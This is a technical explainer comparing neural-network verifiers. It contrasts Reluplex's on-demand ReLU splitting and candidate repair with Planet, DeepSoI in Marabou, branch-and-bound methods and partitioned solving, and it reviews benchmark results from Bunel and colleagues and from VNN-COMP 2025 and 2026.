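The division of labour in Reluplex comes from solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula containing statements about, for example, numbers or arrays can be true. These solvers usually combine two programs. A SAT engine chooses which statements to treat as true or false without using their meaning, and a theory solver checks whether these choices are consistent. For instance, the SAT engine may treat a = b, f(a) = c, f(b) = d and c ≠ d as true, and the theory solver would report that they contradict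 each other.

Some theory solvers have to consider separate cases. For example, suppose a program writes the value v to position i of an array, and reading position j gives the same result before and after the write. Either i and j are different positions, or position i already contained v. A theory solver could explore both possibilities internally, but it would need its own splitting and backtracking.

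In *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories* (2006), Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues proposed that the theory solver send case splits to the SAT engine instead of doing them itself. It sends each split as a lemma, a statement that lists the alternatives and is always true in the theory. The SAT engine then handles the split like its own choices. This makes the theory solver much simpler, and Barrett and colleagues expected it to improve speed too, since SAT engines are designed for reasoning about alternatives.

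The lemma may contain statements that did not occur in the original formula. Unlimited new statements could keep the search going forever, so the theory solver may request splits only on statements from a finite set determined by the formula. The theory solver must also be able to detect every contradiction once the SAT engine has made all the requested splits.

Reluplex meets both conditions. It requests only splits of the form "z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0", one for each ReLU, and simplex can decide the rest once every ReLU has a fixed state. In the 2006 paper, "on demand" means that the theory solver requests the split, whether early or late. Katz and colleagues added the strategy of waiting until repair has failed several times. They point out that the same rules also allow the solver to split every ReLU first and then run simplex on each combination.

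### Planet's search over ReLU states

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduces Planet, which combines a SAT engine with linear programming and does not repair candidates. The SAT engine has variables for the state of each ReLU and searches for a combination of states that allows a counterexample. Before the engine chooses each new state, a linear-programming solver checks the states chosen so far, using a triangle relaxation for each remaining ReLU. If the linear program has no solution, the engine rules out that combination and backtracks. Planet also infers further states from those already chosen.

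Suppose the engine is checking whether y ≤ −0.6 is possible and first makes h₂ active. The triangle relaxation includes h₁ ≥ x, which Reluplex's constraints lacked, so y = 2h₁ − x − 0.5 is at least −0.5. The linear program therefore has no solution. The engine then has to make h₂ inactive, and y ≤ −0.6 is impossible in that case too.

Planet would probably not need even this search. Before searching, it can tighten the bounds by minimising and maximising every variable over the relaxed network, with the forbidden output as a constraint. With y ≤ −0.6, the relaxation limits x to between −0.2 and 0.12. The pre-activation of h₂ is then between 0.3 and 0.62, so h₂ is active and the contradiction follows. The root bound of −0.75 in the earlier sections was inconclusive because its calculation did not use the forbidden output to narrow the ranges.

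Bunel and colleagues note that Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, but that Planet has no rule for deciding which ReLU to split first. Planet also has no equivalent of Reluplex's repair process, which might reach a counterexample while most ReLUs are still undecided. Planet supports max-pooling units, which output the largest of several inputs and are common in image classifiers. Reluplex would have to represent each unit with additional ReLUs.

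### Minimising the total violation

Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, so a repair may break other equations or bounds. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* that repairs and simplex steps can keep undoing each other until a split breaks the cycle, as happened with h₂ in the example. Their procedure, DeepSoI, tries to reduce the violations of all the ReLU equations together. It runs inside Marabou, which began as a new implementation of Reluplex.

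DeepSoI measures the error of one ReLU as

E = min(h − z, h)

The first term is the error if the ReLU is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. Within the triangle relaxation, neither term can be negative, and E is zero exactly when h = max(0, z). The sum of E over all the ReLUs is the sum of infeasibilities. An assignment that satisfies the relaxed constraints and makes this sum zero is a real counterexample.

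A linear-programming solver cannot minimise the sum directly, because each E is the smaller of two expressions. If DeepSoI chooses one of the two terms for each ReLU, however, the sum becomes linear. There are 2^N ways to choose the terms for N ReLUs, so DeepSoI searches them at random:

1. Solve the relaxed linear program. If it has no solution, the subproblem is UNSAT. If the solution satisfies every ReLU equation, return SAT.
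2. Choose the terms that match this solution's ReLU states, and minimise their sum over the relaxed constraints.
3. Pick a ReLU at random, switch to its other term and minimise the new sum.
4. Keep the switch if the minimum has not risen. If it has risen by Δ, keep the switch with probability exp(−βΔ), and otherwise reject it.
5. If the minimum is zero, return SAT. After T rejected switches, stop and split a ReLU. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

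Choosing a term changes what the linear program minimises but not its constraints, so it does not fix the ReLU's state, and the assignment may still move to the other side of z = 0. Unlike a Reluplex repair, each step produces an assignment that satisfies all the linear constraints.

For y ≤ −0.6, the four possible sums have these minima:

| Term for h₁ | Term for h₂ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | h₂ − z₂ | 0.1 |
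| h₁ − z₁ | h₂ − z₂ | 0.1 |
| h₁ | h₂ | 0.6 |
| h₁ − z₁ | h₂ | 0.6 |

All four minima occur at Reluplex's starting point, with x = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.6. Suppose the search starts with one of the first two sums. Switching the term for h₁ leaves the minimum at 0.1, so DeepSoI always accepts that switch. Switching the term for h₂ raises the minimum by 0.5. Wu and colleagues set β to 10, so DeepSoI accepts this switch with a probability of about 0.7%. None of the minima is zero, so DeepSoI eventually stops and triggers a split. For y ≤ −0.4, the first sum reaches zero, for example at x = 0 and h₂ = 0.5, so the procedure returns SAT.

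Marabou's pseudo-impact rule also takes its estimates from these switches. After each switch that DeepSoI tries, the new estimate for that ReLU is half the old one plus half the change in the minimum. In the example, one attempt to switch h₂ raises its estimate from 0 to 0.25, while the estimate for h₁ stays at 0, so Marabou splits h₂. Wu and colleagues used a fixed branching order near the top of the tree, where the estimates are still unreliable.

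If a counterexample exists, the probability that DeepSoI finds it approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, but there is no guarantee about how many steps this takes. Proving UNSAT with DeepSoI alone would require trying all 2^N sums, which is usually impractical. DeepSoI therefore needs to run inside a search tree to be a complete verifier.

### What DeepSoI achieved

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 990 queries for 11 networks, which had between 512 and 5,196 ReLUs, with a limit of one hour per query. The networks classified digits, small photographs and traffic signs, or guided an aircraft along a taxiway. A version of Marabou that solved only the relaxed linear program at each node before splitting settled 463 queries. Adding DeepSoI, with the same initial bounds and branching rule, raised this to 711, and then switching to the pseudo-impact branching rule raised it to 730.

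This is good evidence that working on a candidate before splitting can help, because the first two versions differ only in that step. The gain varied widely between networks. On one taxiway network, the simpler version settled 2 of 90 queries and DeepSoI settled 70. On the two traffic-sign networks, the simpler version already settled all 90 queries, and DeepSoI settled 89 and 90.

Wu and colleagues also varied T, the number of rejected switches allowed before a split. They used 360 queries, a fixed branching order and Marabou's own simplex solver, which can keep the bounds it derives. The last two columns cover only UNSAT queries that every setting solved.

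| T | SAT solved | UNSAT solved | Mean time, UNSAT | Mean nodes, UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 91 | 98 s | 12,948 |
| 2 | 199 | 90 | 129 s | 12,712 |
| 3 | 196 | 90 | 84 s | 6,122 |
| 4 | 204 | 89 | 108 s | 5,586 |
| 5 | 203 | 90 | 137 s | 6,404 |
| 6 | 207 | 89 | 188 s | 8,948 |

Waiting longer before splitting helped DeepSoI find counterexamples, which is its main purpose. At T = 4, it also more than halved the number of nodes in searches on UNSAT queries, which have no counterexample to find. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the bounds that simplex derives while minimising the sums, which remain useful later in the search. Beyond T = 3, however, the extra work at each node took more time than it saved. DeepSoI makes random choices, so some of the variation between neighbouring rows may be noise.

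In the main experiments, T was 2, so DeepSoI delays a split only briefly and may make many splits on a hard query.

Adversarial attacks can also search for counterexamples, usually with much less computation, so Wu and colleagues checked whether DeepSoI found any that a strong attack missed. They took 120 cases in which AutoAttack had found a small change to an image that made a digit classifier fail. Marabou then searched for smaller changes, lowering the limit by 2% at a time until it proved that none existed or 30 minutes had passed. It found a smaller change in 53% of cases, with an average reduction of 26%.

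### What Marabou has kept

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that still has the overall structure of Reluplex. A search engine splits on ReLU states, and at each node a separate procedure looks for an assignment that satisfies both the linear constraints and the ReLU equations. Marabou still has its own simplex solver but can use a commercial one instead. The paper reports that DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex's repair procedure as the default because it performed consistently better. Marabou now chooses which ReLU to split with the pseudo-impact rule instead of a count of repairs.

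Marabou 2.0 also relies on bound propagation much more than Reluplex did. By default, it runs a method equivalent to CROWN at every new node and passes the tighter bounds to the search. A typical node therefore starts with the same kind of bounding as in branch and bound. DeepSoI then searches for a counterexample, and Marabou splits if neither step settles the subproblem.

Marabou's simplex solver now also handles splits more efficiently. At the start, Marabou adds a variable a = h − z for each ReLU, with a ≥ 0. It can then make the ReLU active by imposing a ≤ 0, or inactive by imposing h ≤ 0. Neither bound requires a new equation, so the solver does not have to rebuild its equations after a split. This change more than halved the solver's running time.

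Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version of Marabou on 428 of 745 queries, and at least ten times as fast on 263. The two versions differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show how much of the speedup came from DeepSoI.

Some of Marabou's optional modes do not split on demand. One computes bounds and then passes the entire query to a mixed-integer solver. Another divides the query into parts that several processors solve in parallel. By default, this mode splits the input ranges if the network has ten inputs or fewer, and the ReLU states otherwise.

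## Does branch and bound have to branch up front?

Most branch-and-bound verifiers branch up front in the sense that they split a ReLU without first trying to repair the candidate counterexample, whereas Reluplex splits a ReLU only after several repairs fail. Only some parallel verifiers cut the query into pieces before trying to solve it. Branch and bound does not list every combination of ReLU states before it starts.

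### Listing every combination in advance

Katz and colleagues directed their argument against early splitting at a simpler method, in which an SMT solver without built-in support for ReLUs treats each one as an "or" of its two states. The SAT engine then has to work through up to 2^n cases for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues report that this growth also occurs in practice, so the method works only for very small networks.

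Branch and bound bounds each subproblem first and splits only those that remain undecided. For the one-input network from the earlier sections, the relaxation and one run of the real network are enough to decide any property y > c at the root, without any splitting, unless −0.75 ≤ c < −0.5.

(Read literally, the pseudocode that Bunel and colleagues print does split the original query once before computing any bounds. This adds at most one unnecessary split, and a program can avoid it by bounding the root first.)

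Mixed-integer solvers also split only on demand, even though the encoding declares a binary variable δ for every unstable ReLU at the start. The solver branches on these variables one at a time, and only when the relaxation leaves the query undecided.

An experiment by Katz and colleagues gives direct evidence that branch and bound doesn't have to branch up front. They ran Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, on eight simple satisfiable queries about two ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each, and limited each query to four hours. Gurobi solved three queries in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it solved the three without any case splits and timed out whenever it needed some. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. The timeouts suggest that Gurobi's search was inefficient on this encoding, but not that it had listed the cases in advance.

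### Splitting before repairing

A typical branch-and-bound verifier splits without trying to repair a spurious counterexample. If its bounding method has produced its best bound, only splitting can close the gap between the relaxation and the real network.

With many bounding methods, a verifier can take more gradient steps or add cutting planes before it reaches that point, and either may make a split unnecessary. In the example, adding the constraint h₂ ≤ h₁ + 0.5 at the root is enough to prove y > −0.6. A verifier that adds such constraints also delays its splits, but it uses the time to improve the bound instead of the candidate.

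Branch and bound tests candidates by running the real network at the input that minimises the relaxed output. In the example, this refutes y > −0.4 at the root. Reluplex refuted the same property with one repair.

The two tests differ in which constraints they allow to fail. Running the network satisfies every ReLU equation, but the output may fall outside the forbidden set. DeepSoI keeps the output in the forbidden set and tries to reduce the errors in the ReLU equations. Reluplex alternates between correcting bounds and correcting ReLUs. Repair can change the input several times before it stops, so it may find a counterexample that a single run of the network misses. A branch-and-bound verifier can also try more inputs, for instance with an adversarial attack.

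A branch-and-bound verifier can also use repair. Wu and colleagues added DeepSoI to a standard branch-and-bound search by replacing only the call that solves the relaxation. They point out that the same replacement works in any complete search that splits on cases. Branch and bound therefore doesn't require splitting without repair, although that is a common design choice.

### Reluplex as a form of branch and bound

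Bunel and colleagues argue that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound. A verifier only has to determine the sign of the minimum of s, so it can add the constraint s ≤ 0 to the relaxation and check whether any solution remains, instead of computing a lower bound on s. If no solution remains, the relaxed minimum is positive and the verifier can discard the subproblem. Reluplex uses simplex for this check.

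The other parts of Reluplex also have counterparts in branch and bound:

| Part of the search | Typical branch and bound | Reluplex | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out a subproblem | positive lower bound | relaxation has no solution | relaxation has no solution |
| Finding a counterexample | running the network on candidates | repair | no separate search |
| Choosing a ReLU | estimated improvement in the bound | number of repairs | no priority rule |
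| Choosing a subproblem | often the lowest bound first | no priority rule | no priority rule |

A successful repair ends the search with a counterexample, as does finding an upper bound of zero or less. If repair fails, Reluplex creates the same two child subproblems as any other method that splits on ReLU states.

But the bounds in Reluplex are weaker. Bunel and colleagues describe its relaxation of an unstable ReLU as h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u. The upper bound on h is the constant u, whereas the triangle relaxation uses a sloping line. In the one-input network, this difference lowers the root's bound from −0.75 to −1.5. The rules that Katz and colleagues list omit h ≥ z, so the relaxation in their paper is even looser.

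Bunel and colleagues' own example shows what this can mean for a search. Their network computes

y = −max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

for inputs between −2 and 2, and the property is y > −5. Both pre-activations range over [−4, 4]. If a and b are the two ReLU outputs, the sloping edges give a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − x₁ − x₂)/2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4 and the property is proved without a split. Planet, which uses triangles, finishes before its SAT engine starts.

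With flat ceilings, a and b can both be 4, so the relaxation allows outputs as low as −8. Reluplex therefore finds the candidate a = 1, b = 4, y = −5 and tries to repair it, which can't succeed because the real output is never below −4. Branch and bound, which supposedly branches up front, needs no branches here, while Reluplex spends time on a candidate that the triangles would have excluded.

Reluplex can resolve this case by tightening bounds through the equations. Since y ≤ −5 and b ≤ 4, a must be at least 1, and by the same reasoning b must be at least 1. Both ReLUs would then have to be active, which is impossible because their pre-activations are opposite.

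The classification convincingly describes what each step achieves. It does not predict which verifier will be faster, because it covers programs that divide their time very differently between bounding and repair. But it allows verifiers to be compared by how tight their bounds are and how long they look for a counterexample before splitting, which is more precise than classing them as "up front" or "on demand".

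### Partitioning the query before solving it

Some verifiers really do split before they try to solve anything, usually to keep several processors busy. A search that starts with one problem can use only one processor until the first split, unless the solver itself runs in parallel. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe a scheme called Split-and-Conquer, which they built into Marabou:

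1. Cut the query into N₀ subproblems and give each a time limit of T₀.
2. Let each free processor take a subproblem from the queue and run the Reluplex procedure on it.
3. If a subproblem is SAT, return SAT. If it is UNSAT, drop it.
4. If a subproblem runs out of time, cut it into N smaller ones, multiply the time limit by F, and put them on the queue.
5. If the queue is empty and no processor is still working, return UNSAT.

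In the experiments, N₀ was the number of processors, N was 4 and F was 1.5. T₀, in seconds, was 10% of the network's size. If size means the number of ReLUs, the first three time limits for an ACAS Xu network are 30, 45 and 67.5 seconds.

Marabou makes only the initial cut up front. It makes later cuts in response to timeouts, unless the user removes the time limit, which fixes the whole partition in advance. Inside each subproblem, it still repairs candidates and splits on demand. So this clear case of branching up front comes from the Reluplex line of verifiers itself.

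A call that times out is mostly wasted work. Wu and colleagues prove that on an UNSAT query, fewer than 1 in N calls can time out, where N is the number of new calls each timeout creates (four in their experiments). With N₀ calls at the start, t timeouts lead to N₀ + Nt calls in total, so the fraction that time out, t/(N₀ + Nt), is always below 1/N.

The fraction of time wasted can be much larger than the fraction of calls that time out, because a call that times out runs for its full time limit. If a call times out after 30 seconds and its four subproblems then take 10 seconds each, only one call in five has timed out, but 43% of the processor time is wasted.

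The first split matters because the verifier chooses it with little information. Wu and colleagues give an example in which splitting one ReLU produces two subproblems that take 10 and 300 seconds, and splitting another produces two that take 150 and 160. Both pairs total 310 seconds, but two processors finish the first pair in 300 seconds and the second in 160. They also found that many splits leave at least one subproblem about as hard as the original, or harder.

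To find balanced splits, they use a quantity called polarity:

p = (l + u)/(u − l)

Polarity is 0 if the pre-activation range is centred on zero and approaches 1 or −1 if nearly all of the range is on one side. Marabou considers the first 5% of the unstable ReLUs, in layer order, and splits the one whose polarity is closest to 0. In the one-input network, h₁ has a polarity of 0 and h₂ has one of 0.5. If the verifier could consider both, it would split h₁, but that split settles y > −0.6 only if the verifier then recomputes the range of h₂.

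Another technique removes unbalanced ReLUs before the search begins. Marabou temporarily fixes each unstable ReLU in the state with the smaller range and tries to solve the query for two seconds. If the result is UNSAT, the ReLU must be in its other state, and Marabou fixes it there permanently. It repeats this until a full pass fixes no more ReLUs. In the example, this fixes h₂ as active, because its inactive case contains no counterexample to y > −0.6. This also tries ReLU states before the main search, but each trial fixes only one extra ReLU, so a pass needs at most one trial per unstable ReLU instead of 2^N trials.

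Wu and colleagues compared unpartitioned Marabou with two partitioned versions, with one hour per query. The table shows how many queries each version solved.

| Version | ACAS Xu, 180 queries | Image networks, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| No partition, one core | 141 | 326 |
| Cuts in the input ranges, eight cores | 175 | 241 |
| Splits on ReLU states, eight cores | 170 | 384 |

On the image networks, cutting input ranges solved 85 fewer queries than not partitioning, despite using eight cores instead of one. A poor partition can therefore be worse than none. The gains in the other cases are harder to interpret, because some of them must come from the additional cores.

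### Why waiting cannot shrink the smallest proof

An UNSAT query has no counterexample for repair to find, so a verifier can settle a subproblem only by showing that its constraints contradict each other. Katz and colleagues therefore define a refutation as a tree in which every leaf is UNSAT.

Marabou 2.0 can produce such a tree as a certificate for a separate program to check. Each node represents a stage of the search, and each leaf contains a combination of the linear constraints that shows they cannot all hold. Nodes may also contain lemmas, which are tighter bounds with their own proofs. The certificate doesn't need to record failed repairs, because they don't contribute to the proof.

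Without clause learning, on-demand splitting cannot prove a property with fewer leaves than the smallest branch-and-bound tree that uses the same relaxation. Removing the repairs from a finished run on an UNSAT query leaves a tree of splits in which the relaxation refutes every leaf, and branch and bound could have made the same splits.

The size of the smallest tree depends on the constraints available at each node. For y > −0.6 in the one-input network:

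| Constraints available | Leaves in the smallest proof |
|---|---|
| Reluplex's rules, without bound tightening | 3 |
| Triangle relaxation, with the original ranges | 2 |
| Reluplex's rules, with bound tightening | 1 |

The three leaves in the first row are h₂ inactive, h₂ active with h₁ inactive, and both active. Repairs cannot remove any of these leaves, but bound tightening removes the need to split at all, as the previous section showed.

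A real verifier may not find the smallest tree. With triangles and the original ranges, splitting h₁ first leads to four leaves instead of two. A verifier that delays its first split and detects that h₂ keeps failing can avoid splitting h₁ first, but it still has to make any necessary splits.

Working on a candidate can also produce useful bounds, as in the DeepSoI experiments. This is consistent with the argument, because the additional bounds change the constraints at each node. A branch-and-bound verifier that derived the same bounds could build the same smaller tree.

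Reluplex can discard some needless splits after making them. Suppose it makes eight nested splits and then finds a contradiction that depends only on the first five. It can undo the last three at once, which is called back-jumping. The relaxation still refutes every leaf of the remaining tree, so the limit still applies. Clause learning is different because a recorded conflict can rule out subproblems elsewhere in the tree that the relaxation alone would not refute.

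### What waiting gains and costs

The clearest benefit is that one successful repair can produce an early counterexample and end the search, however large the tree would have become. But some counterexamples are easy to find without repair. Katz and colleagues illustrate Reluplex with the network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), for x between 0 and 1, and ask whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero, raises y to 0.5 and reaches x = 0.5 without splitting. Branch and bound would not split either, because interval arithmetic shows that the first ReLU is always active and the second always inactive, so a linear program settles the query at the root.

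Waiting can also show which ReLU to split. Katz and colleagues expected the repair count to direct splits towards "problematic" ReLUs, although they did not test this separately. Experiments with Split-and-Conquer give a small hint that repairs affect the choice. Wu and colleagues used polarity to decide whether to repair a ReLU by changing h or z. For example, if z = −1, h = 1 and z ranges over [−2, 1], the rule sets h to 0 because the inactive side of the range is wider. They designed the rule to find counterexamples faster, but Marabou also solved more UNSAT queries when polarity guided its repairs and order of search (461, compared with 458 without it). They suggest that different repairs led Marabou to split ReLUs in a better order, but a difference of three queries could easily be chance. Branch and bound can score every ReLU with a single backward pass, without waiting for repairs.

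The main drawback of splitting only on demand is the time spent on repairs that cannot succeed. No repair can succeed in a subproblem without a counterexample, and on an UNSAT query that is every subproblem. Suppose that trying to repair a candidate takes as long as bounding a subproblem, and that the verifier tries repairs only in subproblems that it later splits. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 subproblems, of which L − 1 are split, so repair adds about 50% to the work. On an UNSAT query, splitting on demand then saves time only if it makes the tree at least a third smaller.

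How long to wait before splitting also depends on the rest of the verifier. For networks with at most ten inputs, Wu and colleagues reduced Marabou's repair threshold from 20 to 1 after trying different settings on a small set of queries. (They also give 20 as Reluplex's original threshold, but Katz and colleagues report 5.) With a threshold of 1, splitting on demand is almost the same as splitting immediately. The same configuration also turned on stronger bound propagation. This fits the idea that repair is less useful when bounds are tight, but because both settings changed together, their effects can't be separated. In the DeepSoI paper, Wu and colleagues suggest that easy queries may also favour early splitting, because their verifier spends more time on each subproblem than such queries need.

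## What do head-to-head experiments show?

In 2020, Bunel and colleagues compared Reluplex and Planet with their own branch-and-bound programs on the same queries. Their best program solved many more ACAS Xu queries than Reluplex, even though it had half the time limit. But the programs differed in so many ways that the result is weak evidence about whether a verifier should repair candidates before splitting. The annual competition VNN-COMP provides newer and larger comparisons, but Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was not ranked in 2025 or 2026.

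### Reluplex against branch and bound

Each program ran on one processor core with 20 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of two hours per query, or one hour on the digit classifiers. A SAT verdict counted only if the counterexample was valid.

Reluplex solved 149 of the 188 ACAS Xu queries (79.26%) with a limit of two hours per query. BaBSB, which splits the input using the cut it estimates will raise the lower bound most, solved 185 (98.40%) with a limit of one hour per query. It reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. These totals combine SAT and UNSAT queries, so they do not show whether Reluplex did better on one kind.

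The new programs spent much longer on each subproblem, or node, but needed far fewer of them. Bunel and colleagues measured the average time per node on 20 of the queries. The last column shows how many nodes each program could explore in an hour at that rate.

| Program | Splits | Time per node | Nodes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaB (halves the longest input range) | inputs | 2.11 s | 1,700 |
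| BaBSB | inputs | 1.81 s | 2,000 |
| reluBaB (takes the first unstable ReLU) | ReLUs | 1.69 s | 2,100 |
| Reluplex | ReLUs | 0.30 s | 12,000 |
| Mixed-integer solver with Planet's bounds | ReLUs | 0.017 s | 210,000 |
| Planet | ReLUs | 0.0015 s | 2,400,000 |

At these rates, Reluplex could explore about 24,000 nodes in two hours, twelve times as many as BaBSB could in one hour, but it solved fewer queries. Planet was over a thousand times faster per node than reluBaB but did much worse. The two programs use the same relaxation and the same kind of split, but reluBaB recomputes every neuron's range after each split, and Bunel and colleagues attribute its advantage to the tighter ranges this produces. Neither program repairs candidates, so this comparison concerns bounds, not when to split.

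With a longer time limit, Reluplex would probably have solved some of the 39 queries it failed on, though much more slowly than BaBSB. In Katz and colleagues' original experiments, Reluplex averaged well over two hours per network on one property, at about 0.26 seconds per split, which is close to the 0.30 seconds per node that Bunel and colleagues measured.

Reluplex did well on an easier test set of 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Most programs solved every query within about ten seconds. Reluplex, Planet and the mixed-integer solver were extremely fast, and reluBaB was much slower than the rest. Recomputing every range takes more time than it saves when a query needs little search.

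### Differences other than repair

BaBSB halves input ranges, while Reluplex splits ReLUs, so the main result compares two kinds of split as well as two policies on when to split. The kind of split may not matter much here, since BaB and reluBaB performed about equally well on ACAS Xu. But part of BaBSB's lead comes from choosing its splits well.

The programs also used different linear-programming software. Reluplex and Planet kept their original solver, the free GLPK, while the others used Gurobi, a commercial solver that is potentially faster. Bunel and colleagues warn readers to take this into account. However, Reluplex and Planet are written in C++, and the new programs are written in Python, which is usually slower.

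The encoding of the properties may have added work for Reluplex. Reducing a property to a single output can require taking a maximum, which Reluplex could represent only with extra ReLUs. Katz and colleagues had instead divided such properties into separate queries.

The method reluBaB is a closer match for Reluplex because it also splits ReLUs, but it never repairs a candidate. The two also differ in their relaxation, how they choose a ReLU, whether they recompute all the ranges, and their linear-programming solver. The most controlled comparison is between BaB and BaBSB, which differ only in which input range they halve. No two methods in the study differ only in whether they try a repair before splitting.

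### Results on image networks

On the convolutional digit classifiers, four ReLU splitters (Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and reluBaB) solved none of the queries that a mixed-integer solver could solve in 100 seconds. Only BaBSR and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, matched or beat the mixed-integer solver, so Bunel and colleagues left the other programs out of the harder tests.

Only one of the four programs uses repair, so repair cannot be the main reason for these failures. For reluBaB, the likely reason is the time needed to compute bounds. At 0.17 seconds per linear program, computing the ranges of a quarter of the smaller classifier's 1,226 neurons would take over 100 seconds, so reluBaB may not have finished even one subproblem.

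Bunel and colleagues gave BaBSR and the mixed-integer solver the same ranges, so this comparison is fairer than most in the study. It provides no evidence about repair, which neither program uses. The choice of queries also favoured the mixed-integer solver, because it had already solved all of them. Reluplex never ran on the harder queries or with the full hour, so its failure shows only that it was slow on the easy ones.

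Another test set varied one feature of a network at a time. More inputs, wider layers and smaller margins made the queries harder for almost every program, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the query rather than the method. The test set had only 27 networks, so this evidence is limited.

### VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026

The VNN-COMP organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Most teams choose a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU, and the others choose one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. A correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools earn no bonus for finishing before the time limit.

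*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. Thirteen tools took part the next year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported the results below for nine of them. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries.

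| Tool | Score | UNSAT | SAT | Penalties | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | yes |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | yes |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | yes |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | yes |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | yes |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 | yes |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | yes |
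| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | no |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 | no |

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also came first and second in a smaller track of six benchmarks, with 600 and 574 points. Vibecheck was a newcomer that its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months, mainly with an AI coding assistant. It combines several kinds of bounds with a mixed-integer solver and branch and bound on a GPU.

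Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine branch and bound with bound propagation on a GPU, as in the previous year. None of the four leading teams mentions repairing candidates when describing its tool. NeuralSAT is the closest of the four to Reluplex in structure because it combines a SAT-style search with a separate theory solver, but that solver uses bounds to rule out combinations of ReLU states.

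This table breaks down the results by benchmark. Each cell gives the number of UNSAT verdicts followed by the number of SAT verdicts.

| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139; 47 | 139; 44 | 139; 47 | 54; 38 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 121; 29 | 120; 29 | 118; 28 | 120; 29 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 418; 662 | 390; 573 | 387; 660 | 161; 662 |
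| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 127; 33 | 104; 33 | 88; 31 | 0; 33 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 139; 38 | 100; 36 | 75; 35 | 0; 35 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 96; 24 | 84; 24 | 70; 24 | 28; 24 |
| Certified training | 60 | 27; 11 | 16; 4 | 6; 10 | 0; 11 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 50; 50 | 50; 50 | 39; 50 | 31; 34 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 14; 45 | 14; 13 | 14; 7 | 11; 0 |

ACAS Xu no longer separates the leading tools. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, while Reluplex solved 79% of nearly the same set in two hours. α,β-CROWN took 1.5 to 2.4 seconds on each of the first ten queries, all UNSAT. These networks don't require a GPU, since nnenum proved all 139 true properties without one. As in 2020, some of the success may come from splitting inputs, which PyRAT can do on small networks.

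The SAT ReLU benchmark contains the kind of query used to prove that verification is NP-hard. Its networks encode random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, so the right answers are known in advance. Four tools solved all 100 queries. NNV found all 50 counterexamples but produced no proofs.

### Counterexamples and proofs

Repair helps most directly with SAT queries, so its value depends partly on how many of these a simple attack can't solve. SuperSimple's results give a rough estimate of that number because it never splits. It runs an adversarial attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if these fail.

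On the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple solved at least one query, its attack alone found 1,007 counterexamples, 93% as many as the 1,087 found by α,β-CROWN, the winning tool. Its bounds, computed without splitting, returned 544 UNSAT verdicts, about a third of α,β-CROWN's 1,607. Each tool found 662 of its counterexamples on the safeNLP benchmark. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple found 81% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN.

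SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so some of its failures may be due to hardware. For example, it returned no UNSAT verdicts on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, perhaps because it ran out of time on these larger networks or because the benchmarks contain few properties that are easy to prove. The gap in proofs is therefore an upper estimate of what splitting adds.

On the malware benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 queries and α,β-CROWN solved all 150. Almost none of these queries needed a split, so the results don't show which splitting policy is better.

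The ReluSplitter benchmark is more informative. It includes both original networks and rewritten versions that compute the same functions but have more unstable ReLUs. SuperSimple's attack found all 24 counterexamples, but its bounds proved only 28 of the 96 true properties. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96. The tools differed here in their ability to prove properties, and repairing a candidate can help with that only indirectly.

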